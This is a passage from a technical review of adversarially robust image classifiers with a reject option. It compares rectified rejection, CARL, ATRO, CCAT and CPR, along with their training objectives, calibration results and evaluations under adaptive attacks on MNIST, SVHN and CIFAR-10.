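$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\ell(x^*,y;\theta) + \lambda\,\ell_{\text{RR}}(x^*,y;\theta,\phi)\big],\qquad x^* = \underset{x'\in\mathcal{N}(x,\epsilon)}{\text{argmax}}\;\ell(x',y;\theta)$$

The classifier has weights $\theta$ and the head has weights $\phi$. PGD finds the altered image $x^*$, and both outputs are trained on it. The first term trains the classifier to predict the right label, while the second trains the head to estimate how reliable the classifier's answer is. Pang and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1 without tuning it and also combined the head with TRADES and CCAT.

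During joint training, the network could reduce $\ell_{\text{RR}}$ by changing the target $q_y$, which comes from the classifier, instead of improving the estimate. If the rectified confidence were 0.3, for example, the classifier could lower the loss by giving the true class less probability. Pang and colleagues therefore stop the gradient through the target, so training treats $q_y$ as a fixed number in this term.

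The method also stops the gradient through $q$ when the classifier is right. In that case the estimate $qA$ is at most equal to the target, and the network could otherwise close any gap by raising $q$, which would make it more confident about images it already labels correctly. With this gradient stopped, training can close the gap only by changing $A$. When the classifier is wrong, the gradient still flows through $q$, so an estimate that is too high also lowers the confidence in the wrong class. According to Pang and colleagues, these stops keep training from concentrating on easy images and leave the classifier's best solution unbiased.

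### What the separability theorem promises

A learned factor will not be exact, so the theorem allows it an error level $\xi$ between 0 and 1. The head meets this level at an input if either of two bounds holds there:

$$|A(x)-A^*(x)| \le \frac{\xi}{2} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \left|\log\frac{A(x)}{A^*(x)}\right| \le \log\frac{2}{2-\xi}$$

The first bound limits the difference between the learned and ideal factors, and the second limits their ratio. By the theorem, if the head meets level $\xi$ at an input and the confidence there exceeds $1/(2-\xi)$, the rectified confidence is above 1/2 for a right answer and below 1/2 for a wrong one.

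The proof under the additive bound takes two lines. For a right answer $A^* = 1$, so $A \ge 1-\xi/2$. For a wrong answer, $qA^* = q_y \le 1-q$, and the error adds at most $q\xi/2$. Hence

$$\hat q \ge q\Big(1-\frac{\xi}{2}\Big)\;\text{ if right},\qquad \hat q \le 1 - q\Big(1-\frac{\xi}{2}\Big)\;\text{ if wrong.}$$

The two limits add up to 1, so they are equally far from 1/2, on opposite sides. The limit for right answers is above 1/2 exactly when $q > 1/(2-\xi)$.

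If $\xi = 0.5$, the factor can be off by up to 0.25 and the confidence must be above 2/3. Suppose the sign reader's confidence is 0.7. If its answer is right, the factor is at least 0.75, so the rectified confidence is at least $0.7\times0.75 = 0.525$. If its answer is wrong, the true class has a probability of at most 0.3 and the error can add $0.7\times0.25 = 0.175$, so the rectified confidence is at most 0.475. A threshold of 1/2 therefore separates right answers from wrong ones. At a confidence of 0.6, the lower limit for a right answer would be 0.45 and the upper limit for a wrong one would be 0.55, so a misread sign could score higher than one read correctly.

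With $\xi = 0$, the required confidence is 1/2 and the theorem reduces to the lemma. As $\xi$ approaches 1, so does the required confidence. Rejecting every input with confidence below 0.6 allows an additive error of about 0.17 in the factor, while a cutoff of 0.9 allows about 0.44. The stricter cutoff also rejects more correct answers, which is a serious drawback for adversarially trained networks because their correct answers often have low confidence.

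### The attacker chooses where the head must be accurate

Pang and colleagues write that separability prevents an attacker from fooling the label and the rectified confidence at the same time, but this holds only where the head is accurate. An attacker who wants "80" accepted with confidence 0.7 needs a factor of at least 0.71, while the ideal factor is at most 0.43. The theorem guarantees that the attacker can succeed only by finding an image on which the head is wrong by at least 0.28, but it doesn't rule out such an image within the budget.

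The head is a differentiable neural network, so PGD can search for such images as it does for misclassified ones. Training gives limited protection because the attack in the training objective searches for images that fool the classifier and ignores $\phi$. Pang and colleagues mention that the attack could include the head.

They also remark that some $\xi$ below 1 exists wherever the head does better than a random guess, meaning a constant factor of 1/2. That constant is never off by more than 1/2, so it meets the additive bound with $\xi = 1$. But the head has to beat the constant at the particular image. A head that does so on average may still be far worse at the image an attacker selects, and if it is only slightly better there, the theorem applies only when the confidence is close to 1.

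To verify the theorem, Pang and colleagues attacked the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with 10-step PGD, used the true labels to compute $\xi$ at each image, and kept the images with enough confidence to satisfy the theorem's conditions. On these images, the rectified confidence separated right from wrong answers perfectly, as the theorem guarantees. At the usual settings, about 2,760 images qualified, and only 42 of them were misclassified. An attack of this kind makes such a network misclassify roughly 4,600 images, so the guarantee covered about 1% of the wrong answers.

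The developer can increase coverage by lowering the temperature, the number by which the network divides its scores before converting them into probabilities. A temperature below 1 pushes confidence towards 1 without changing any predicted class. At a temperature of 1/16, about 5,100 images qualified. However, lowering the temperature makes the head's task harder, because the true-class probabilities also move towards 0 and 1, leaving fewer intermediate values from which the head can learn to tell right answers from wrong ones.

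### Is the head easier to learn than a robust classifier?

Pang and colleagues estimate how hard the head is to train, in response to Tramèr's argument that robust detection is nearly as hard as robust classification. They divide the range from 0 to 1 into intervals of width $\xi/2$. Picking the interval that contains $A^*$ guarantees an additive error of at most $\xi/2$, so learning the factor becomes a classification task with $2/\xi$ classes, or 20 classes for $\xi = 0.1$. The ratio bound gives another count, and they use the smaller of the two.

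They then compare this with familiar tasks. If a network gets 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has 10 classes, and 70% on CIFAR-100, which has 100, its accuracy on a 20-class task should fall between the two. They conclude that perhaps 70% to 90% of test images would meet the error level of 0.1.

The count is higher than it needs to be. If the head outputs the midpoint of each interval, intervals of width $\xi$ are enough, which halves the number of classes to 10. The comparison is much weaker, because the number of classes is a poor guide to difficulty. Deciding whether a classifier is right has only two possible answers, yet the oracle table shows how poorly confidence separates them under attack. Pang and colleagues say that more classes usually, but not necessarily, make a task harder. Their 70% to 90% also comes from accuracy on clean images, whereas an attacker needs only one image in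 the ball where the head fails.

For that case they suggest looking at certified classifiers with the same number of classes, which makes the problem one of robust classification again. By their count, a head with $\xi = 0.1$ throughout the ball has a robust 20-class task, while the classifier it is supposed to correct has a robust 10-class one. A coarser head looks easier, since $\xi = 0.5$ needs only 4 classes, but it requires confidence above 2/3.

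Tramèr's reduction sets a limit that doesn't depend on the number of classes. Suppose the network labels a clean image correctly with enough confidence, and the head meets its error level everywhere within $\epsilon$ of that image. Then rejecting any input whose confidence or rectified confidence is too low ensures that the clean image is accepted with the right label and that no altered version within $\epsilon$ is accepted with a wrong one. The share of images that meet both conditions can't exceed the best possible robust accuracy at $\epsilon/2$. Learning the head well enough for many images therefore needs at least as much data as robust classification at half the budget, though Pang and colleagues may be right that the head is easier to learn than a robust classifier at the full budget.

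### What the published experiments found

The main experiments use the trained rectified confidence alone as the rejection score. The theorem also requires a separate confidence cutoff, so its guarantee doesn't directly apply to these experiments.

Pang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of up to 8/255 and attacked them using 100-step PGD with 10 restarts. The figures below are accuracies on accepted images, with thresholds set to keep 95% of correct answers.

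| Training and rejection score | Clean | 8/255 | 16/255 | $\ell_2$, 128/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard adversarial training, confidence | 86.52% | 57.30% | 34.77% | 69.10% |
| Standard adversarial training, rectified | 86.91% | 58.21% | 35.32% | 70.24% |
| TRADES, confidence | 86.07% | 57.62% | 37.55% | 67.88% |
| TRADES, rectified | 86.47% | 58.52% | 38.06% | 68.97% |
| CCAT, confidence | 92.44% | 51.68% | 45.12% | 67.07% |
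| CCAT, rectified | 94.12% | 53.89% | 48.02% | 67.98% |

Rectified rejection scores higher in all twelve comparisons, mostly by around one percentage point. With roughly 9,000 accepted images, each figure has a sampling error of about half a point, so a single gain of 0.9 points would be weak evidence. The consistency across three training methods makes a small real improvement likely, but it is very small next to the oracle's. Under 10-step PGD, confidence reached 57.23%, rectified rejection 58.39%, and the oracle, which uses the true-class probability, 88.75%. Rectified rejection therefore closed less than 4% of the gap between confidence and the oracle.

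Most of that improvement may come from the training rather than the new score. In a comparison of different versions of the method, one row appears to use the jointly trained network with its plain confidence. It reached 58.49% under the same attack, slightly above the result with the rectified score. Clean accuracy was also slightly higher, at 87.12% against 86.91%. If that reading is right, a developer could remove the head after training without lowering either result on this test.

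Temperature made a larger difference. Lowering the temperature in the head's loss to 1/8 raised accuracy under 10-step PGD to 61.12% and reduced clean accuracy to 85.18%. At 1/16, both fell, to 55.15% and 80.22% respectively.

The 100-step attack targets only the classifier, not the rejector. Stronger attacks of this kind lowered the scores. With standard adversarial training, rectified rejection fell from 58.21% to 57.57% when the attack ran for 1,000 steps, and to 54.08% under the strongest of three other attacks. With CCAT, it fell much further, from 53.89% to 36.48%, under an attack that targets each wrong class in turn.

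The results look different under AutoAttack, where accuracy is 48.62% before rejection and 84.32% after. Accuracy rises largely because AutoAttack returns the clean original when it fails to fool the classifier on an image. The rejector then has to distinguish clean images the classifier gets right from altered images it gets wrong, which is much easier than judging images that have all been attacked.

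Pang and colleagues also designed adaptive attacks to get wrong answers past the rejector. These attacks add a second goal to the classifier's loss, such as raising the logarithm of the rectified confidence, and vary that goal's weight. They tried five such objectives, each with 500 steps and 10 restarts, and report that rectified rejection still did better than the baselines. In that comparison, networks that rejected by confidence scored between 52.04% and 57.88%, depending on the attack and the training method.

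A separate test measured the smallest perturbation that fools both the classifier and the rejector. Fooling both took an $\ell_\infty$ perturbation about 2.6 times as large as fooling the classifier alone. The best alternative rejector performed almost as well, at 37.54 compared with 38.58 for rectified rejection in the same units. An attack counted as successful only if its rejection score exceeded the median score of the training images. A rejector deployed with that threshold would refuse about half of its training images, so the safety margin at an ordinary threshold is probably smaller.

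### Nothing in the objective protects small perturbations

The training loss does not depend on the distance between $x^*$ and $x$, except that the distance is limited to $\epsilon$. It treats a rejection after a change of one step per colour value the same as a rejection after eight, and no term requires the network to keep answering within an inner radius. Rectified rejection therefore does not specifically train for low stratified risk at any particular $\alpha$.

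Rectified rejection has a weaker safeguard than a radius against rejecting slightly altered images. Its training target depends on whether the answer is right, so unlike CCAT, it doesn't learn to lower the confidence on an image merely because someone altered it. If the network still correctly reads a slightly altered sign as "60", the ideal factor is 1, so the head should leave the confidence unchanged. Adversarial training also helps keep that confidence from dropping sharply under small changes.

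An attacker can still cause a rejection by lowering either part of the product. Suppose the network correctly classifies a sign with confidence 0.8 and the rejection threshold is 0.5. If a small perturbation lowers the factor from 1 to 0.6, the rectified confidence falls to 0.48 and the car gets no speed limit, even though the classifier's answer hasn't changed. Training never searches for such images, because its attack maximizes the classification loss. Chen and colleagues did search for them and measured a total robust loss of 0.512 to 0.518 for rectified rejection on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, slightly worse than the 0.500 to 0.507 for an adversarially trained network that rejects by plain confidence.

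## How do other trained rejectors treat small perturbations?

Like rectified rejection, most other methods that train a classifier to reject leave small perturbations unprotected. Two apply no penalty for rejecting a perturbed image, and one applies the same penalty whatever the size of the perturbation. Another goes further and trains the network to be unsure about images that have barely changed. Only one, from the 2022 workshop paper that introduced an early form of the metric, trains for two perturbation radii.

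### Free rejection of altered images

Laidlaw and Feizi call their trained rejector Combined Abstention Robustness Learning (CARL). It adds a "reject" class to the network's ordinary classes and trains them all together, so a prediction needs no search. The objective is a weighted sum of two errors:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\mathbf{1}\{f(x)\ne y\} + \lambda \max_{x'\in\mathcal{N}(x,\epsilon)} \mathbf{1}\{f(x')\notin\{y,\bot\}\}\Big]$$

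Like robust error with detection, this objective penalizes rejecting an unaltered image but not rejecting an altered one, so a classifier that answered only on the original photographs would reduce the objective to zero.

A real network can't change its output that abruptly, so a rejection region that comes very close to the clean images tends to cover some of them. On CIFAR-10, doubling $\lambda$ from 1/2 to 1 raised the share of clean images that one version of CARL rejected from 3.7% to 30.0%. Many of the images it still answered may therefore have been close to the rejection region, though the rejection rate on clean images doesn't measure how close.

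The objective also can't be minimized directly. A tiny change in the network's weights usually changes no predicted class, so the error counts are flat almost everywhere and gradient descent has no slope to follow. Training needs a surrogate, a smooth loss that stands in for the real one. For clean images CARL uses the usual $-\log p_y(x)$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the true class. For altered images Laidlaw and Feizi tried two surrogates:

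$$\ell^{(1)} = -\log\big(p_y(x')+p_\bot(x')\big), \qquad \ell^{(2)} = \big(-\log p_y(x')\big)\big(-\log p_\bot(x')\big)$$

Both are meant to be low when either the true class or the reject class has nearly all the probability. But if the network slightly favours rejecting a barely altered image, the first, $\ell^{(1)}$, tends to make rejection much more probable, even where the network could have learned the right answer. For example, if an altered "60" sign gets 0.2 for "60", 0.5 for rejection and 0.3 for "80", the gradient of $\ell^{(1)}$ pushes up the scores of "60" and rejection in proportion to their current probabilities, so it pushes rejection 2.5 times as hard as "60".

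One other part of CARL's training loss works in the opposite direction. It penalizes the $\ell_1$ norm of the gradient of $z_y - \max_{i\ne y} z_i$, the true class's lead over its nearest rival. For small $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, that norm is the fastest rate at which an attacker can shrink the lead. The rival may be the reject class, so the penalty should push the nearest rejected input farther from the original. Laidlaw and Feizi included the penalty because it improved generalization, and it does not protect any particular radius.

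PGD, the attack used during training, often failed to maximize $\ell^{(1)}$ or $\ell^{(2)}$ directly, so Laidlaw and Feizi had it raise the highest wrong-class score above the scores of both the true class and the reject class. The attack sometimes jumped over thin regions of wrong answers that lay between where the network answered correctly and where it rejected. Using progressively smaller steps helped the attack find these regions.

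In 2021, Sheikholeslami and colleagues also added a reject class, but trained the network with a certified defence. As Chen and colleagues describe it, the network has to either classify an altered image correctly or detect it. Rejecting an altered image anywhere in the ball satisfies that requirement, however close the image is to the original.

### One price for every rejection

Adversarial training with a rejection option (ATRO), which Kato and colleagues proposed in 2020, does put a price on rejecting altered images. It trains a classifier $h$ and a separate rejection function $r$, and accepts an input only if $r(x)>0$. Each rejection costs a constant $c$, and the attacker works against both functions at once:

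$$\max_{x'\in\mathcal{N}(x,\epsilon)} \Big(\mathbf{1}\{h(x')\ne y,\ r(x')>0\} + c\,\mathbf{1}\{r(x')\le 0\}\Big)$$

This is the total robust loss with a constant rejection penalty, before any surrogate replaces it. Because the loss takes a maximum, each input incurs the penalty at most once. Suppose three sign readers never misread the "60" sign. The first answers on perturbations up to half the budget and rejects larger ones, the second answers only on the original photograph, and the third rejects every photograph, including the original. All three have a loss of $c$. A classifier that rejects any perturbation at the edge of the budget can therefore also reject the original and every smaller perturbation without increasing its loss.

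The same conclusion follows from the general formula for the total robust loss, which for a constant price becomes

$$L_\epsilon = s(0) - (1-c)\,p_{\text{rej}} + c\,\big(s(1)-s(0)\big)$$

It depends only on the two ends of the robust error curve and the share of clean rejections. The shape of the curve between the ends, which shows how close to the original input the rejections begin, does not affect it.

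A low constant loss $c$ for rejection can also make it worthwhile to reject everything. The leading CIFAR-10 model has a standard robust error of about 26% at 8/255. With $c = 0.2$, a classifier that rejected every image would have a lower loss than that model.

### Training a network to be unsure

CCAT, the method that rejected 99.30% of MNIST digits after tiny changes, has no reject class and no price. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, change the label that the network learns for an altered image. Half of each training batch is clean and keeps its ordinary labels. For the other half, an attack looks for the perturbation that gives some wrong class the highest confidence, and the network then learns a mixture of the true label and a uniform guess over all $K$ classes. At distance $r$ from the original, the target is

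$$\tilde y = \lambda(r)\,\text{onehot}(y) + \big(1-\lambda(r)\big)\frac{1}{K}, \qquad \lambda(r) = \Big(1-\min\big(1,\tfrac{r}{\epsilon}\big)\Big)^{\rho}$$

Here onehot$(y)$ puts all the probability on the true class. Stutz and colleagues set $\rho = 10$, which makes the target fall very fast. The table gives the probability that a ten-class network should assign to the true class, with $\rho = 1$ for comparison.

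| Distance, as a share of the budget | $\lambda$ with $\rho=10$ | Target for the true class, $\rho=10$ | Target for the true class, $\rho=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.02 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.96 |
| 0.1 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 0.91 |
| 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.82 |
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The formula for $\lambda$ is the same as the ramp rejection loss with $t=10$, but as the perturbation grows, the ramp lowers the loss for rejecting, while CCAT raises the loss for a confident correct answer. At a tenth of the perturbation budget, a network that gives the true class 0.99 and divides the rest evenly has a cross-entropy loss of 3.99, while one that matches the target has a loss of 1.97. Training therefore penalizes the confidence the network would need to have its answer accepted, so the loss for rejecting a slightly altered image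 is in effect negative.

Stutz and colleagues set the rejection threshold so that the network rejects at most 1% of the clean images it labels correctly. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, this gave a confidence threshold of about 0.6. If a network matched its training targets exactly, its confidence would drop below 0.6 once the perturbation reached 5.7% of the budget. With their SVHN budget of 0.03, that is less than half a step on the 0-to-255 pixel scale. With their MNIST budget of 0.3 and a similar threshold, it would be 0.017, slightly below the 0.02 at which Chen and colleagues found rejections.

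The match is good enough that the fast decay is probably the main cause, but this is an inference. Training applies the target only at the perturbations its attack finds, and $\ell_\infty$ attacks often end near the edge of the budget, where the target is uniform. The network may therefore be interpolating much of the transition close to the original. A simple test would be to retrain with $\rho = 1$, which keeps the target above 0.6 up to 44% of the budget, and measure how far the nearest rejections move.

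Stutz and colleagues wanted a steep transition to low confidence so that the network would reject kinds of attack absent from training, including perturbations larger than the training budget. They argue that a network can sensibly extend a uniform prediction beyond the budget, but not a high-confidence one. The sooner confidence drops as perturbations grow, the flatter the network's output is near the edge of the budget and the more easily confidence stays low beyond it. Rejecting small perturbations is therefore partly a by-product of the steep transition that helps the method reject unfamiliar attacks.

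CCAT rejects small perturbations because its labels train it to, not merely because rejection is free. Chen and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation budget of 8/255, and it failed on every image once they counted rejections within a twentieth of that budget as errors. In the same tests, Sheikholeslami and colleagues' classifier, which has an extra reject class, had practically the same loss under every rejection loss tested, so almost no image failed only because it was rejected.

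### Training for two radii

*Revisiting Adversarial Robustness of Classifiers With a Reject Option*, the 2022 workshop paper, proposed stratified adversarial training with rejection. The method trains the classifier to accept and correctly label small perturbations, and lets it reject larger ones that it can't label correctly. CARL's first surrogate is enough to illustrate what such an objective can look like, though the published loss may differ in form:

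$$\max_{x'\in\mathcal{N}(x,\alpha\epsilon)} -\log p_y(x') \;+\; \lambda\max_{x''\in\mathcal{N}(x,\epsilon)} -\log\big(p_y(x'')+p_\bot(x'')\big)$$

The first term rises whenever the true class loses probability within the inner radius, whether to a wrong class or the reject class. The second term allows either the true class or rejection out to the full budget. With $\alpha = 0$, the first term covers only the clean image, and the formula becomes CARL's objective without the gradient penalty.

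An objective with two radii needs two attacks per training image instead of one, and the developer has to choose $\alpha$ before training. If the application later needs a larger inner radius, the loss does not require answers for perturbations between $\alpha$ and the new radius. The same researchers removed the need to choose $\alpha$ before training in 2023 with CPR. Their experiments compare CPR with CCAT, rectified rejection, the extra reject class and plain confidence thresholds, but not with their own earlier method, so it remains open whether that method has an advantage over CPR when the inner radius is known.

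Addepalli (2021), in *Boosting Adversarial Robustness Using Feature Level Stochastic Smoothing*, shares this goal but doesn't use a radius. The method is meant to keep altered images that an adversarially trained model can classify correctly and reject those it would probably misclassify. The network draws random samples at one of its feature layers and rejects images with low confidence. Rejection therefore depends on how hard an image is for the model to classify, which often increases with the size of the perturbation but doesn't have to. The method could still reject a barely altered image if the model has difficulty classifying it.

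### When the surrogate has the wrong minimum

Training may fail even with the right objective, because it minimizes a surrogate for the true loss. A surrogate is calibrated if, at each input, bringing its expected value close to the minimum also brings the expected true loss close to its own minimum. Without calibration, a learner can minimize the surrogate perfectly and still answer where it should reject.

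Shah, Chaudhari and Manwani study this problem in *Towards Calibrated Losses for Adversarial Robust Reject Option Classification*, using a linear classifier, which is much simpler than a neural network. There are two classes, $+1$ and $-1$. The classifier computes a score $z = w\cdot x$ with $\|w\|=1$, answers $+1$ above $b$, answers $-1$ below $-b$, and rejects in between. The attacker can perturb the input by at most $\epsilon$ in $\ell_2$ norm, which moves the score by at most $\epsilon$. Every rejection incurs the same loss $c$, which is below 1/2.

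Let $p$ be the probability that an input's label is $+1$, and suppose $b$ is at least $\epsilon$. For scores at or above the middle of the rejection band, the expected worst-case loss is as follows.

| Score of the input | What the attacker can cause | Expected loss | With $c=0.2$, $p=0.6$ | With $c=0.2$, $p=0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $b-\epsilon$ | Rejection, whatever the label | $c$ | 0.20 | 0.20 |
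| Between $b-\epsilon$ and $b+\epsilon$ | Rejection if the label is $+1$, a wrong answer if it is $-1$ | $pc+1-p$ | 0.52 | 0.28 |
| Above $b+\epsilon$ | A wrong answer if the label is $-1$ | $1-p$ | 0.40 | 0.10 |

For $p$ between 0.2 and 0.8, the classifier should reject. Above 0.8, it should answer with a score beyond $b+\epsilon$. A score in the strip around $b$ is never optimal, because there the attacker can choose whether the classifier rejects or answers. The best score therefore jumps over the strip as $p$ passes 0.8.

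Shah and colleagues prove that no differentiable convex surrogate is calibrated for this loss. The jump at $p=0.8$ explains why. The expected value of a calibrated surrogate would have to be lowest in the rejection region when $p$ is just below 0.8, and beyond the strip when $p$ is just above 0.8. At exactly 0.8 it would be lowest in both places and, because it is convex, everywhere between them. That includes the strip, where the true expected loss is 0.36 instead of 0.20.

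They also rule out surrogates whose expected value is quasi-concave in the score, meaning that between any two scores it never drops below the lower of its values at those scores. Such a surrogate is always lowest at an extreme score, which is a firm answer, even when both labels are equally likely and the classifier should reject. The same property helps in ordinary robust training, where Bao and colleagues showed in 2020 that it gives calibration for linear classifiers without a reject option.

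Shah and colleagues' general criterion for calibration appears to be wrong as printed. It requires the surrogate's minimum to lie beyond $b+\epsilon$ for every $p$ above 1/2. With $c = 0.2$ and $p = 0.6$, that means answering at an expected loss of 0.40 when rejecting would give a loss of 0.20 under the paper's own loss formula. The two negative results still hold because the arguments above use the correct switching point of $1-c$.

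The error matters more for the surrogates they recommend. They conjecture that shifted versions of two non-convex losses, the double sigmoid and the double ramp, are calibrated, and support this with plots. Several plots with $c = 0.2$ show the minimum moving to the far right at $p = 0.6$ or lower. This is evidence against calibration at those settings, although they present it as the desired behaviour.

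Their experiment on artificial two-dimensional data doesn't support the conjecture either. A straight line separates the classes except for a few flipped labels, yet the classifiers trained with the double sigmoid loss were right on at most 51% of the points they accepted. The experiment does show the danger of a low constant rejection penalty. With $c = 0.2$ and training points perturbed by up to 0.2, one classifier rejected every test point, perturbed or not, for a loss of exactly 0.2.

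These theorems cover linear classifiers that use one score both to answer and to reject. ATRO has a separate rejection function, and CARL is a neural network with an extra class, so the theorems don't show whether these methods' surrogates are calibrated.

The linear problem is easier with two radii. An input with label $y$ fails if the attacker can get it rejected within $\alpha\epsilon$, which requires $yz \le b+\alpha\epsilon$, or accepted with the wrong label within $\epsilon$, which requires $yz < \epsilon-b$. If the developer sets $b = (1-\alpha)\epsilon/2$, both thresholds equal $(1+\alpha)\epsilon/2$. Except for inputs exactly at the threshold, the stratified robust risk is then the standard robust error of the same linear classifier, without rejection, at that smaller radius. The calibrated surrogates of Bao and colleagues therefore apply directly, though Shah and colleagues don't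 consider this case. The intermediate cost $c$, which forced the best score to jump over the strip, no longer appears. A ramp brings intermediate costs back, because the loss then falls gradually as $yz$ increases, and this equivalence no longer holds.

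## How well do these classifiers hold up under attack?

In the only broad comparison available, CPR had the lowest measured loss on all three image datasets under most rejection losses. The gain was large for handwritten digits under heavy perturbation and modest for photographs, where even the best classifier failed on 38% to 81% of images, depending on the dataset and the perturbation budget. CPR's designers built the attacks used to produce all these figures, so the figures depend on how strong those attacks were.

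### Two attacks with opposite aims

Measuring stratified risk requires the two searches introduced earlier. The inner attack searches for a rejection within $\alpha\epsilon$, and the outer attack searches for an accepted wrong answer within $\epsilon$. If the classifier rejects when its confidence is low, a single search can't do both, because the inner attack has to lower that confidence while the outer attack has to produce high confidence in a wrong answer.

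The usual PGD attack is designed only to change the label, so it is poorly suited to either job. It can stop just past the decision boundary, where CPR rejects the image, as happened with the attacked "60" sign in the earlier example.

A tester needs to run the outer attack only once per image, because its successes count at every $\alpha$. The tester repeats the inner attack at each $\alpha$ above zero, because its successes depend on the inner radius.

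Like any error rate measured by attack, the result is only a lower bound on the true risk, because another attack might succeed where these failed. When two defences are compared, the one tested with weaker attacks will look better than it is.

Many detectors that seem effective against fixed attacks fail once the attacker knows how they work, as *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* (2026) notes in its review of the field. It concludes that showing a detector works requires testing it against both a standard attack and an adaptive one, designed with full knowledge of the defence.

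### Fitting the attacks to each defence

Chen and colleagues built an inner and an outer attack for every method they tested. They designed each attack by finding the quantity that determines acceptance, then pushing it in the harmful direction.

| Defence | Inner attack | Outer attack, tried for each wrong class |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold, including CCAT | Lower the confidence | Raise the probability of the wrong class |
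| Extra reject class | Raise the probability of the reject class | Raise the probability of the wrong class |
| Rectified rejection | Lower the rectified confidence | Raise the wrong class's probability times the learned factor |
| CPR | Make the predictions before and after its search differ | Make both predictions the same wrong class |

CPR is the hardest of these to attack, because its decision depends on the result of another search. Let $h_j(z)$ be the probability that the base classifier gives class $j$ on image $z$, and let $T(z)$ be the image at which CPR's search from $z$ ends. For each wrong class $j$, the main outer attack looks for

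$$\underset{z\in\mathcal{N}(x,\epsilon)}{\text{argmax}}\;\big[\log h_j(z)+\log h_j(T(z))\big]$$

A high value means that the classifier answers $j$ both before and after the search, so CPR accepts the wrong answer. One of the inner attacks reverses a sign:

$$\underset{z\in\mathcal{N}(x,\alpha\epsilon)}{\text{argmax}}\;\big[\log h_j(z)-\log h_j(T(z))\big]$$

Here the classifier favours $j$ before the search but not after it, so CPR rejects. Two simpler inner attacks lower the classifier's confidence, one at $z$ alone and the other at both $z$ and $T(z)$. They should work because CPR's search reduces the probability of the predicted class further, so a prediction that starts out weak will probably change.

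Gradient attacks depend on how $T(z)$ changes with $z$, but CPR's search provides no usable gradient because each of its steps keeps only the sign of a gradient. Chen and colleagues get around this with a standard technique called backward pass differentiable approximation. The attack runs CPR's search exactly to find $T(z)$, but computes gradients as if $T(z)$ moved by the same amount as $z$. They justify this approximation by the small consistency radius. The approximation is reasonable for the colour photographs but rougher for MNIST, where the radius is much larger.

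Each attack ran for 200 steps from five starting points with three step sizes. The outer attack above repeats this for every wrong class, so it takes 27,000 steps on a CIFAR-10 image, which has nine wrong classes, and each step reruns CPR's ten-step search. An image counts as a failure if any attack in the collection succeeds on it. For outer attacks, the collection also includes AutoAttack, which does not account for rejection.

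### The conditions of the comparison

Chen and colleagues compared the methods on MNIST, using a small convolutional network (LeNet), and on SVHN and CIFAR-10, using a ResNet-20. They measured robustness on 1,000 test images per dataset and ordinary accuracy on 9,000. Where a method had an adjustable threshold, they matched its rejection rate on clean images, as described earlier.

Every classifier was tested at two perturbation budgets. "Seen" attacks use the budget from training, which is 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on the photographs. "Unseen" attacks are the same kind of attack with larger budgets of 0.4 and 16/255.

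With 1,000 images, a measured loss near 0.5 has a sampling error of about 1.6 percentage points. Chen and colleagues ran each experiment only once, with fixed random seeds, so their results don't show how much retraining would change the numbers. Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026), in *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, trained each of their CIFAR-10 networks three times. The standard deviation of robust accuracy was usually below one point, but for TRADES with one kind of image augmentation it was 7.8. The single run matters less when comparing CPR with confidence thresholds, since both appear to use the same trained networks, whereas rectified rejection, CCAT and the extra reject class each needed their own.

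Chen and colleagues also modified the extra-reject-class method that Sheikholeslami and colleagues published, replacing its certified bounds with PGD because they weren't studying certificates. The resulting network rejected no clean images on MNIST or SVHN, so it was hardly acting as a selective classifier, and its results are weak evidence of how the published version would perform.

### The measured losses

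The table gives the total robust loss for a step at 0.05, which equals the stratified robust risk at $\alpha = 0.05$. Lower values are better.

| Method | MNIST seen | MNIST unseen | SVHN seen | SVHN unseen | CIFAR-10 seen | CIFAR-10 unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training, confidence rejection | 0.085 | 1.000 | 0.539 | 0.882 | 0.501 | 0.895 |
| TRADES, confidence rejection | 0.061 | 1.000 | 0.472 | 0.874 | 0.500 | 0.849 |
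| CCAT | 0.926 | 0.994 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Extra reject class | 0.135 | 1.000 | 0.662 | 0.903 | 0.533 | 0.905 |
| Rectified rejection | 0.088 | 1.000 | 0.552 | 0.885 | 0.513 | 0.887 |
| Adversarial training, CPR | 0.039 | 0.097 | 0.442 | 0.853 | 0.433 | 0.829 |
| TRADES, CPR | 0.042 | 0.133 | 0.380 | 0.813 | 0.429 | 0.781 |

CPR beats confidence rejection in all twelve comparisons that hold the training method, dataset and budget fixed. The most striking result is on MNIST with a budget of 0.4, where CPR fails on about 10% or 13% of digits and every other method fails on nearly all of them.

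On CIFAR-10, at the perturbation budget used in training, the TRADES network without rejection fails on 51.3% of images. Adding a confidence threshold lowers this only to 50.0%, while adding CPR lowers it to 42.9%. About half of the remaining failures occur without an attack. CPR with TRADES rejects 9.57% of clean images and misclassifies 13.7% of the rest, so it fails on about 22% of clean images.

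For the photographs, a step at 0.05 is a very lenient test of rejections. At a budget of 8/255, the inner radius is 0.4 grey levels, and ordinary image files store only whole levels, so they can't store a change that small. The leniency makes little difference for CPR, whose loss on CIFAR-10 is 0.429 both at this step and at 0.2, where the inner radius is 1.6 levels. CCAT still fails on every image with a budget of 16/255 and a step at 0.2, where the inner radius is 3.2 levels.

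Chen and colleagues claim in their abstract that CPR reduces the total robust loss on CIFAR-10 by at least 7.3%. This is the relative reduction for the squared ramp under unseen attacks, where the loss falls from 0.849 with the best earlier method to 0.787 with CPR, or 6.2 percentage points. "At least" covers the five rejection losses in the main comparison. The appendix adds the linear ramp, for which the loss falls from 0.849 to 0.800, a relative reduction of 5.8%.

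A loss of 0.78 means failing on nearly four images in five. At 16/255, all the classifiers fail on most images, and I doubt that many developers would choose between them based on these results. The results at 8/255 are more useful. The smallest relative reduction in the main comparison at that size was 12.8% on CIFAR-10 and 18.0% on SVHN.

### Where CPR does worse

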